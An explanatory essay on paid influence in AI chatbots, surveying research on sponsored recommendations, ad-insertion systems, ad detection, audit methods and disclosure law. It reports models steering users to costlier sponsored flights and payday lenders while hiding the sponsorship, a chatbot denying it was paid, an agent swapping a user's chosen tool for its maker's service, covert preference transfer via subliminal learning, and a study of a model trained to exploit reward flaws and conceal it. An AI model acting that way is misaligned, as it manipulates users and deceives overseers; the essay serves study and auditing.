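The system prompt is the easiest way to introduce commercial influence, since the operator only has to add a sentence. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond when such a sentence conflicts with the user's interest. Each model played a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not order it to. The user then asked for a flight, and the model could choose between a sponsored one and an unsponsored one at roughly half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so bias toward particular airlines can't explain the results.

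Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. The table gives results for five of the newer models in this experiment and two others.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 71% |
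| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 61–76% | Up to 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 60% or more |

The disclosure figures come from an experiment in which the user asked to book a particular unsponsored airline. Grok brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in about 94% of trials when it reasoned first. The table shows how often the models then failed to make the sponsorship clear. Claude almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it hardly ever revealed the sponsorship either. (The paper gives conflicting figures for how often Claude raised the sponsored flight at all, 28% to 50% in its text and 56% to 90% in its table.)

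The researchers detected no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers. The models favoured sponsors through what they recommended, emphasised and left out, so fact-checking each answer would have found nothing wrong.

In the payday experiment, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The system prompt told the model to promote well-known payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". That condition gave every model a reason to leave the lenders out, but only Claude consistently did. The nine other models promoted them at least 60% of the time.

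### What the models weigh

Wu and colleagues also varied the user's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted the models' choices to a formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

Here cₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, cₙ the price of the other one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ converts the total into a probability. The parameter α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is the weight it gives to the extra cost relative to the user's wealth, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission.

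Most models had a moderate to high α and responded to the user's loss. They responded less consistently to the commission, which the researchers set at 1, 10 or 20%. Merely telling a model that a sponsor exists may therefore account for most of the sponsor's influence on its recommendations. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time on average.

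An operator might try to protect users by adding an instruction to act only in the customer's interest. When the researchers tested this, many models recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more in nearly every condition, often more than 90% of the time. An operator would have to test such an instruction before relying on it.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-4o recommended it in 45%, well below the roughly 71% that Maier and colleagues infer from the original paper. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime.

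The percentages also depend on how researchers classify the replies. Both teams used another language model as a judge. Maier and colleagues at first included the tested models' private reasoning in the judge's input, and the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed because the word "sponsor" appeared there. The measured concealment rate was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original paper.

Maier and colleagues then added a short user request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the OpenAI models. The models evidently could compare the flights fairly, but the sponsorship had changed how they used the comparison. A price table gives less protection to someone who is asking for help with debt rather than comparing two products. In the debt test, both OpenAI models promoted payday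 lenders in all 200 of their trials.

### Do operators give such instructions?

These experiments show what a model may do if its operator asks it to favour a sponsor, but they are not evidence that OpenAI, Google or Microsoft has asked. An instruction to favour advertisers in ChatGPT's answers would break OpenAI's promise of answer independence. Some chatbots already openly represent a business, including travel sites' assistants and the Sponsored Agents that OpenAI is testing, so their users have more reason to expect a sales interest.

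An operator's ordinary quality tests might not reveal how much a promotional instruction worsens a model's answers. *Ads that Talk Back*, a 2024 paper on personalised advertising in chatbots, found that prompting models to serve ads lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

The operator can easily trace a payment to the instruction, because it has the prompt's text and knows who paid, but tracing the payment to a sentence in an answer is harder. Suppose the instruction raises the share of answers that mention a telescope from 30% to 45%, and every answer that would have mentioned it anyway still does. The payment then accounts for 15 of every 45 mentions, but the operator can't tell which 15 from the answers alone.

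### Selling each word

Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed a way for advertisers to bid on the words themselves. Most of the researchers worked at Google Research. In their token auction, each advertiser supplies a bid and a language model that writes the way the advertiser would like. Before each token, the system averages the models' probabilities, giving more weight to higher bids:

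q(t) = Σ bᵢpᵢ(t) / Σ bᵢ

Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that advertiser i's model gives to token t, and bᵢ is the advertiser's bid. The system picks each token using the averaged probabilities.

Suppose an airline and a resort share an ad for Hawaii, and the next word will be either "fly" or "stay". The airline's model gives "fly" a probability of 0.8, and the resort's gives it 0.2. If the airline bids $3 and the resort $1, the combined probability of "fly" is (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ÷ 4 = 0.65.

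The airline pays only if its bid changes the word. The system draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "fly" if the number is below the probability. Without the airline's bid, that probability would be 0.2, so a draw of 0.1 produces "fly" either way and the airline pays nothing. A draw of 0.5 produces "fly" only because the airline bid. The airline then pays the lowest bid that would have been enough, which is $1, since (1 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

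This rule applies the causal definition of influence to a single word. It keeps the random draw fixed and compares the result with and without the bid, so it can identify the exact words the airline's money changed. But it takes the earlier words as given. If "fly" leads to a sentence about airports and "stay" would have led to one about beaches, the rule doesn't compare the two sentences.

Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the auction with invented brands and a modified version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. As the airline's share of the total bids fell, the text changed from an ad for the airline to a joint ad, and then to an ad for the resort alone. When two competitors, "Gamma Hotel" and "Beta Resort", made similar bids, the system sometimes advertised a nonexistent "Gamma Resort" or "Beta Hotel". *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024)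 points out that an advertiser could also win every word of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for the next word, which would have been its name.

The token auction was meant for a space set aside for commercial content, where one label could cover everything. *Truthful Aggregation* deals with the assistant's reply itself. It aims for replies that make this total large:

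τ log π(y|x) + Σ rᵢ(x, y)

π(y|x) is the probability that the ordinary model would give reply y to question x, and rᵢ is the value of that reply to advertiser i. The number τ sets how much the ordinary model's preference counts. With a low τ, advertisers could pull the reply a long way from what the model would normally write. The whole reply is then a compromise, with no separate sponsored passage to label.

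### AdSteer

*AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a system that promotes products while a model writes an ordinary answer. The system first matches the user's question to ads using short phrases about what people want, which for a grammar checker might include "improve analytical writing". It then loads the advertiser's keywords and checks for them as the model writes.

AdSteer waits until the model has started a keyword by itself. If the first two tokens match and the keyword isn't finished, it raises the probability of the tokens that would continue it:

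P′(v) ∝ P(v) × exp(b)

P(v) is the model's original probability for token v, and b is the strength of the push. The symbol ∝ means that the system then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A small trained network sets b at each step and lets it fade.

Suppose a maker advertises a telescope called the Nova Star Scout, and each word of the name is one token. After writing "Nova Star", the model would normally continue with "Scout" 20% of the time and with something else, perhaps a cheaper telescope in the same range, the other 80%. A push of b = 2 multiplies the weight of "Scout" by about 7.4, which raises its probability to 7.4 × 0.2 ÷ (7.4 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 65%.

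The results can look like ordinary advice. In one example, the answer to a search for herbal supplements for bloating includes the sponsored product Enzymedica BeanAssist in a list of recommendations and again under "Tips". In another, about a statistical fallacy in politics, the news site FiveThirtyEight appears as further reading beside Oxford University Press and the Brookings Institution. The paper describes no label telling the user which of these names an advertiser had paid for.

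Lin and colleagues report that AdSteer greatly improves trust. On a set of shopping searches, its versions scored 77 to 84 out of 90 for trust, while earlier methods scored 34 to 38. The scores came from another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, whose instructions defined trust partly by whether the brand mentions would make users suspect hidden motives. An ad could therefore score well because readers wouldn't recognise it, and Qiu and Mei say readers often fail to recognise ads woven into chatbot replies. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

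The billing rules also make labelling difficult. An advertiser pays when a complete keyword appears, and a keyword doesn't have to be a brand. The paper's price weights cover product features such as "noise cancellation" and general phrases such as "running shoes". An advertiser could therefore pay for a sentence that doesn't mention its brand, and a label attached only to brand names would miss it.

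A charge also doesn't prove that the advertiser changed anything. If a keyword has only two tokens, the model may complete it before AdSteer starts steering it, but the software still records a completed mention. Under Dütting and colleagues' rule, an advertiser would owe nothing for a word that would have appeared anyway.

AdSteer's operator could record more than what is in the bill, because the software has the probabilities from before and after each push. For example, it could record that a payment raised the probability of "Scout" from 20% to 65% at a particular place in the answer. It would still have to generate other versions of the answer to find out whether the payment also changed the sentences that follow, which give reasons for choosing the Scout.

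AdSteer is a research prototype that Lin and colleagues tested mainly with the open model Qwen3-8B. The major assistants in Qiu and Mei's May 2026 survey all visibly separated paid ads from answers.

### Writing the answer before the ad

If the system first writes an answer without ads, the operator can use it as a baseline for judging the final version. Some retrieval auction designs use the same idea. For example, the design in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (Han and Dai, 2026) excludes ads that add too little value relative to ad-free content.

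Because Xu and colleagues insert finished ads between an answer's sentences, the operator can check each ad in advance and mark where it begins and ends. Deleting the marked passages restores the original answer exactly.

Advertisers in this design bid on broad subjects, called genres, and don't see the user's question. The system estimates how well each gap in the answer fits each genre. Suppose a telescope shop bids $2 for astronomy and $0.50 for toys. If a gap after a paragraph about first telescopes has a 70% chance of fitting astronomy and a 20% chance of fitting toys, the system values the shop's ad there at $2 × 0.7 + $0.50 × 0.2 = $1.50. The payment affects which ad fills the gap but doesn't change the text around it.

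*PILA* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a system of the same name that makes the ad part of the answer's prose. One model writes an ad-free answer. A second, smaller model receives the question, the answer and the ad, and rewrites the answer with the sponsored passage between machine-readable tags. The operator could turn the tags into a visible label or remove them before the user sees the text.

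Because the second model returns a whole new answer, it could also change words outside the tags. For example, it might add a tagged sentence about one maker's telescope and soften an untagged warning about wobbly tripods. Comparing the two versions would reveal this if the operator kept both. Xu and colleagues' design avoids the problem by never rewriting the answer.

PILA's operator can also adjust how strongly the text promotes the product, using a number ρ:

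log P_ρ = log P_PILA + ρ log(P_PILA / P_ref)

P_PILA is a word's probability in the model trained to insert ads, and P_ref is its probability in the same model before that training. If a promotional word has a probability of 0.3 after the training and 0.1 before it, setting ρ to 1 gives the word a weight of 0.3 × (0.3 ÷ 0.1), or 0.9. Treated as one alternative, all the other words get a weight of 0.7 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.54. After rescaling the two weights to sum to 1, the promotional word's probability is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.54), or about 62%.

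In both designs, an operator could trace the ad to a particular passage and show what the system had written before adding it. But comparing the final answer with the stored one shows only what the insertion changed. If the first model's system prompt included an instruction to favour the operator's own shop, the "ad-free" answer would already favour it. The same would be true if the model had acquired that preference in training.

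### Preferences that nobody seems to have bought

Models acquire preferences for particular companies' services. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for code in 30 situations where a program needs an outside service, such as speech recognition. Across about 590,000 usable responses, the code used Google's and Amazon's services most often. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's services in 98.6% of its responses.

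The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when a model uses every provider equally and approaches 1 when it uses only one of many. The median was 0.80. With five providers, the index reaches 0.80 only if one provider receives all the use, but with more providers, a score of 0.80 allows some variety.

Some models also replaced a service that the user had chosen. One of the researchers had asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to fix code that used Dragonfly, an open-source speech tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. Given the same request, GPT-3.5 fixed the code and kept Dragonfly.

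That example looks like self-preferencing, since Google made the model and sells the service, but the wider results suggest a less deliberate cause. DeepSeek used Google's speech recognition almost every time, with no obvious reason to promote it. Both cases could be explained by the amount of example code on the web that uses Google's services. The experiments measured only what the models chose, so they can't establish the cause, and they provide no evidence that Google or Amazon paid for the preference.

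Coding agents seem to favour their makers' products more consistently. According to the newsletter post *The Quiet Bundling*, Claude chose Anthropic's software development kit, the code that connects a program to the company's models, more than 80% of the time when free to choose, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's nearly every time. When told that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude kept choosing Anthropic's at about the same rate.

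The makers benefit from these choices whether or not they intended them, because a program built on a company's kit will usually bring that company business. Anthropic or OpenAI may have trained its agent mostly on examples that use its own kit because those were the examples its engineers had. The agents' choices can't show whether either company meant to promote itself, but internal records could.

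Some preferences from training are easy to override. In the skincare experiments in *Incumbent Advantage*, models always chose the one real brand over invented ones when the products were otherwise identical. A competitor's lead of less than 0.1 stars in customer ratings was enough to remove that preference. Authoritative-sounding marketing language, including made-up claims of clinical evidence, could also lead the models to choose a competitor. A brand could therefore change these models' recommendations through a product description, without influencing their training.

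### Could someone buy a preference in training?

An operator could also deliberately train a model to promote products. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier research system, LLM-Auction, whose training balances advertising revenue against the user's experience. They point out that such a model needs retraining whenever the set of ads changes. Training is therefore poorly suited to a two-week campaign for telescopes, but the need to retrain would matter less to an operator promoting its own shop, which stays the same from year to year.

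Searching the training data for a brand's name could fail to reveal a paid-for preference, as work on subliminal learning shows. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues, in which one model acted as a teacher and another as a student. The researchers told the teacher that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned the student on the numbers alone. The data didn't mention cats, but the student sometimes picked up the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and even using phrases such as "Purrfect!"

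If the teacher model strongly favored a telescope maker, a student might acquire that preference in the same way, and an auditor who read every line of the fine-tuning data would find only numbers. Parikh's results on running shoes showed that training examples with almost no brands in them can change which brand a model recommends. That shift appeared to be accidental, but subliminal learning suggests that someone could pass on a preference deliberately without naming the brand in the data.

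It is uncertain how often this could happen in practice. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model. Another team found it in a second open model. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, other kinds of training may not pass on preferences in this way. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Either way, the experiments show that data can look clean and still pass on a preference, but not that any company has used the method to promote a product.

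Companies pay for training data, as licensing deals with publishers show, but a deal to use a magazine's articles is different from a deal to make a model prefer a telescope. If a telescope maker did buy such a preference, its contract might identify the examples the operator had added to the training data. The operator could then train one copy of the model with those examples and one without, and compare how often each recommended the telescope. This would be expensive for a large model and would measure only an average effect, because each recommendation depends on weights that all the training data helped to set, and no record links a particular sentence to the examples the telescope maker paid for.

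## Can users, software or outside auditors detect the influence?

An operator can check its own contracts, prompts and logs to see how a payment affected its chatbot's answers, but everyone else has to judge from the answers themselves. Researchers have tested whether people notice advertising in a chatbot's replies and whether software can detect it. Marketing firms have compared thousands of ChatGPT's answers with the ads below them.

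### What users notice

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), an early version of *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and wove personalised product recommendations into its replies. They told 179 participants in the United States that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each participant used a version with no ads, one with unlabelled ads, or one with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply that contained an ad. The researchers ran each version on both GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of 28 to 31 people. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter.

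In the groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. This was a reasonable guess, since models often name well-known brands without anyone paying, and the participant had no way to tell why these two appeared.

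According to the paper's introduction, 49.15% of participants did not notice any ads even with a disclosure. That figure seems to describe only the groups with labels, in which 29 people, about half, neither noticed nor clicked the "Sponsored" link. It therefore measures how many people missed the label, some of whom may still have suspected advertising. Only four people clicked the link. About 18 instead asked the chatbot about the advertising, and one of them later complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise.

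People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled ads rated it as more credible and more helpful than people who used it without ads. Tang and colleagues suggest that the product links looked like references. Ratings were lower when the replies carried an ad label. With about 30 people in each group, the size of these differences is uncertain. The ads could also end up in participants' own writing. In one teacher's cover letter, the chatbot added a sentence about using Canva, a design tool, to make classroom materials.

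Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people chose as well as what they noticed. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Each participant used either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

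| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

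Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. For the chatbot told to persuade, 22.3% of people reported bias and their accuracy averaged 80.1%, so the average detection score was 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). Most people didn't suspect anything, but those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

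People chose sponsored books 61.2% of the time with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, compared with 26.8% with a neutral chatbot and 22.4% with a search engine. The instruction to persuade therefore added about 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot. The comparison with the search engine doesn't isolate this effect because the interface also differs. Putting sponsored books first in the chat had no clear effect by itself.

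The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true reduction could be as large as 12 points or there could be none. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one. Still, more than half the participants chose a sponsored book after being warned that the chatbot would promote some books. The label didn't change how the chatbot argued, and the models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

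Much of the persuasion consisted of underselling the other books. The chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and it often added caveats to the rest. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these caveats and perfunctory descriptions, but the researchers didn't vary these tactics directly, so they can't say whether the tactics caused the choice. A reader who sees a short, flat description can't tell whether the book is dull or the chatbot is steering them towards another one.

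The experiment covered one shopping session and one kind of cheap product, and people may be more careful when they buy a telescope or take out a loan. On the other hand, the sponsored books were chosen at random. A real advertiser would target people already likely to want its product, which could make the persuasion more effective and harder to notice.

### What ad detectors find

Software can check far more answers for ads than a person can. Researchers usually build a detector by collecting ordinary answers, having a language model insert ads into some of them, and training a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. A simple classifier counts words, so phrases such as "unbeatable value" might make it more likely to flag an answer. Larger classifiers, based on the same kind of network as a language model, take the surrounding sentences into account. Some also mark the exact words of the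 ad, which an ad blocker would need in order to remove them.

Heineking and colleagues tested whether advertisers could escape such detectors by changing the style of their ads. The training data came from answers by Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat to 9,062 queries, most of them commercial. Several language models had inserted ads for real products into 13,996 of the answers. The researchers then wrote new instructions for overt and covert ads, with either a rational or an emotional appeal. An overt rational ad for a telescope might praise its lens and price at length, while a covert one might list it as one option among several. The researchers made nine new test sets, each with 1,904 answers containing ads, by changing the instructions, the model that wrote the ads, or both.

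The detectors that locate the exact words of an ad were very effective and coped well with most changes of style. The lightweight detectors, which count words and would run easily on a phone, were brittle. This matters because ad blockers usually run on the user's device. All the ads in the data were synthetic because Heineking and colleagues knew of no public collection of real ads written into chatbot answers.

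Even a good detector could raise many false alarms if few answers contained ads. Suppose it finds 95% of the answers with ads and wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 answers, of which 100 contain ads, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only about one in six of its warnings would be right.

These detectors can't find influence that leaves no promotional wording. Suppose an assistant recommends three telescopes in plain language. The operator's software may have ranked the first one on merit, or moved it up from third because the maker paid. If the text is identical in both cases, a classifier has to give it the same score. It also can't flag a telescope that was left out, because the answer doesn't mention it.

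The classifiers may also miss favouritism that was already present in their training data. The answers labelled ad-free came from commercial services. If one of those services already favoured a partner's products, the classifier learned to treat such answers as organic. Qiu and Mei note that the strong results for ad detection concern inserted text, and that an auditor needs to compare an answer with a baseline to detect a change in framing or an omission.

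### Running the same questions twice

In a paired test, as in the shoe-brand example, the tester asks the same questions with and without the suspected influence. If the questions differed, their effect on the answers could be mistaken for an effect of the payment. For example, a telescope will appear more often in answers about stargazing than in answers about gifts.

Because the answers vary from one run to the next, a small effect takes many of them to detect. Suppose an assistant names a brand in 20% of its answers, and the auditor wants to be able to detect a rise to 22%. By convention, an auditor might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80% power). The number of answers needed in each group is approximately:

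n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.22, this gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 6,500

The auditor therefore needs about 13,000 answers in total. Detecting a rise from 30% to 45% would take only about 160 in each group, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Outsiders can find a large bias with a small sample, but they may easily miss a payment that shifts a few per cent of recommendations, which could be worth a great deal to a brand when millions of people ask.

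The calculation assumes that the auditor is testing one brand and that the answers are independent. An auditor who checks 50 brands at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms even if nobody has paid. A common correction divides the 5% by 50, which raises the number of answers needed in each group to about 14,000. Asking one question 6,500 times would give a precise result for that question but reveal little about how the assistant treats other questions.

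Maier and colleagues, who repeated the sponsored-flight experiments, warn that small differences in implementation can produce large differences in results, so an auditor should publish the exact questions, settings and scoring rules. They used AI agents for the replication and say this reduced the work from weeks to hours.

Obtaining answers without the influence is the harder problem for an outsider. Comparing ChatGPT's free and Go plans, which carry ads, with the more expensive plans, which do not, may not isolate the effect of ads, because the more expensive plans may also offer a different model, more time for reasoning or more web searches. If a telescope appears in 22% of answers on the free plan and 20% on an ad-free plan, the ads might have caused the gap, or the models might differ in which products they name for other reasons. The comparison can also miss a real effect. If OpenAI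 had trained one model to name more products because this helped its ad business, and used that model on every plan, the comparison would find no influence.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reported that free users can turn ads off in exchange for a smaller daily message allowance. This makes a better test possible. An auditor could open many new free accounts, turn ads off in a random half, and ask the same questions in all of them on the same days. The auditor would need to stay well below the smaller allowance and check that both halves were using the same model. The test would show whether turning ads on changes an account's answers, but it would miss any influence that reaches both halves.

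Advertisers could also run a test themselves. A telescope maker could toss a coin each week to decide whether to run its ChatGPT campaign, and record how often ChatGPT names its products on accounts that have no history with the brand. Over enough weeks, model updates and seasonal demand would affect the weeks with and without ads about equally. If buying ads influenced the answers in the brand's favor, ChatGPT would name its products more often in the weeks with ads, unless the effect carried over into the weeks without them.

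### What observers of ChatGPT's ads have measured

The largest published counts so far come from marketing firms, which observed the ads without switching anything on or off. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) describes a study by SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software. The company ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July 2026 and saved each answer, its sources and any ad. Ads appeared with 12,974 of the answers (26%), always as a single offer below the answer.

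The advertiser's website was among the answer's sources in 3.63% of these cases, and the exact page the ad linked to was a source in only 12 cases. The answer named the brand in 4.44%. In a smaller set of 3,697 ads, Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* found the advertiser in the answer 5.4% of the time and among the cited sources 3.3% of the time. Seer Interactive is a marketing agency, and both firms sell services to brands that want to appear in AI answers, so they benefit if clients believe that ads alone won't get them into those answers.

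Some marketers quote a different figure, that 88% of advertisers do not appear in the answer their ads run beside. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) opens with it as a finding about AI answers in general, but it comes from an earlier SE Ranking study of Google's AI Mode, a version of Google's search that replies with generated text. Search Engine Land reported that 11.53% of the advertisers' domains were among the sources AI Mode cited for the keywords they advertised on, which leaves about 88%. The equivalent figure for ChatGPT is 96%. The 88% are advertisers whose websites were not cited. KampaignLab describes these answers as not mentioning the brand, but an answer can name a brand without citing its site.

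The low overlap is evidence that buying an ad doesn't guarantee a mention in the answer above it, since the brand appears there only 4 or 5% of the time. But it doesn't show that ads have no effect, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have named the same brands if they hadn't advertised. Advertising could have about doubled their mentions from 2.2% of those answers, or their mentions could have fallen from 8%.

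Overlap also depends on how the ad system chooses ads. SE Ranking judged 14.35% of the ads to be no closer in meaning to the prompt than an ad picked at random. For example, a prompt about subscribing to a newspaper brought up an ad for an electricity supplier, which had no reason to appear in the answer. Even if none of the mismatched advertisers appeared in the answers, leaving out their ads would raise the share of answers naming the advertiser only slightly, to about 5.2%. Brands may also choose to advertise because ChatGPT rarely recommends them, which would keep the overlap low whatever effect the ads have on the answers.

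Some possible effects would never show up as overlap. The comparison site BestMoney placed at least 13.56% of the ads in the study. An answer could favour the kind of loan that BestMoney's partners sell without naming the site. It could also leave out an advertiser's strongest competitor, or encourage people to buy something when borrowing it would do. Each of these answers would count as one in which the advertiser didn't appear.

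SE Ranking's study of AI Mode compared advertisers with similar websites that didn't advertise, matching them on measures such as incoming links and visibility in ordinary search. The advertisers were cited no more often. The comparison group makes this better evidence, although it concerns Google. The study could still have missed an effect if the advertisers were weaker in ways the measures didn't capture and the ads raised their citations to the level of the others.

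SE Ranking also bought ChatGPT ads for about two weeks, and its 48 ads were shown more than 97,000 times. Deda reports the clicks and the disappointing number of sign-ups. The campaign could have been a small experiment if the company had switched it on and off at random and tracked its place in ChatGPT's answers.

Comparing answers from before and after the ads began is weaker still. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* found that the average number of sources per answer rose from 5.7 in late November 2025 to 10.4 from the start of December, and that the brands' visibility rose from 41.3% to 46.2% over December. The agency concluded that OpenAI was building credibility in preparation for ads. Many other explanations also fit the timing. OpenAI might have improved its search or changed the model, and the questions had shifted towards buying during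 the Christmas season. Seer Interactive also arrived at its explanation after ads had been announced, when it knew what it was looking for.

Outsiders can more easily check promises about where ads appear, because the ads are visible on the screen. OpenAI says it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, yet SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts and 28.76% of its news and politics prompts. This doesn't establish a breach, because SE Ranking's categories are broader than OpenAI's. Many of the news and politics prompts, for example, were about newspaper subscriptions. But anyone can read the prompts to settle whether OpenAI broke its promise.

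In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an October article for the Brookings Institution, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examine who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. OpenAI could distribute ads unevenly among users even if the ads never affected the answers.

### What inside access would add

Qiu and Mei say an auditor should be able to establish that a commercial intervention took place, identify which part of the system it affected, and estimate how the answer would have differed without it. They add that users or auditors should be able to contest the effect, for example by opting out. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a difference, but they can rarely trace it to a cause. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs, and suggest independent audits of system prompts.

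An auditor inside the company could run the same question with and without one payment signal, keeping the model, the retrieved pages and the random draws the same. If the software is otherwise exactly repeatable, any answer the signal doesn't affect will be identical word for word, so a single changed answer is enough to show an effect.

This makes small effects much easier to find. If mentions rise from 20% to 22%, at least 2% of answers must have changed. An auditor who asks 80 questions then has at least an 80% chance of catching a change, because the chance of seeing none is at most 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%. The outsider needed 13,000 answers for the same chance. Large systems often produce slightly different text even with the same settings, so the auditor would first have to run the unpaid version twice to see how often its answers differ. Measuring the size of the effect would take many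 more than 80 questions.

Removing a signal works only if the auditor knows which one to remove. An auditor can't simply switch off a preference the model acquired in training, and a 2025 experiment suggests how much access matters for detecting one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, from Anthropic and elsewhere, gave a model a secret aim. They first trained it on invented documents about supposed flaws in the software that scores a model's answers during training. According to one document, that software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, whether or not chocolate suited the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

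Four teams examined the model without knowing its aim or how the model had acquired it. The three teams that found the aim had the model's weights and training data. They could search the data and use tools that pick out recognisable concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only put questions to the model, as a member of the public might, and did not find the aim.

One team's failure is not enough to show that outside testing can't work, and an auditor checking for paid recommendations would have a better idea of what to look for. The three successful teams also had an advantage that auditors of a commercial model might lack, because the training data described the flaws in plain English. If a model had picked up a preference for a telescope maker through subliminal learning, searching the training data for the maker's name would not reveal it.

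## What does the law count as paid content?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a statute that defines an organic answer, so lawyers must apply older rules. American broadcasting law applies when there is a payment, American consumer law when there is a misleading impression, and EU consumer law mainly when someone pays for a higher rank. An operator can therefore owe users a disclosure under one of these rules but not another, and an auditor who proves that a payment changed an answer still has to show that the operator broke the law.

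### Payola

In the 1950s, American record companies paid disc jockeys to play their songs, a practice known as payola. Listeners assumed that the station had picked the records on merit. After congressional hearings exposed the payments, Congress tightened the Communications Act in 1960. Under Section 317 of the act, a station that accepts money, services or anything else of value for broadcasting something must announce during the broadcast that it is paid for, and by whom.

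The duty depends on the payment alone. Nobody has to show that the station would otherwise have played a different record, or that the record was bad. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than a test of whether the payment changed the playlist, because a cheque is enough evidence.

The act exempts things that suppliers provide free for use on the air. A record company can send a station a free copy of a song, but in examples that Congress considered in 1960, 50 or 100 copies of one release, sent in return for airplay, counted as payment. A telescope maker's product feed resembles the single copy, since an assistant needs the price and description to list the telescope.

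Stations also pay songwriters and music publishers for the right to play their songs. That isn't payola, because the station is the one paying, as an AI company is when it licenses a newspaper's articles. But if a publisher accepted a lower fee in exchange for airplay, it would be giving the station something of value, and the station would have to announce it.

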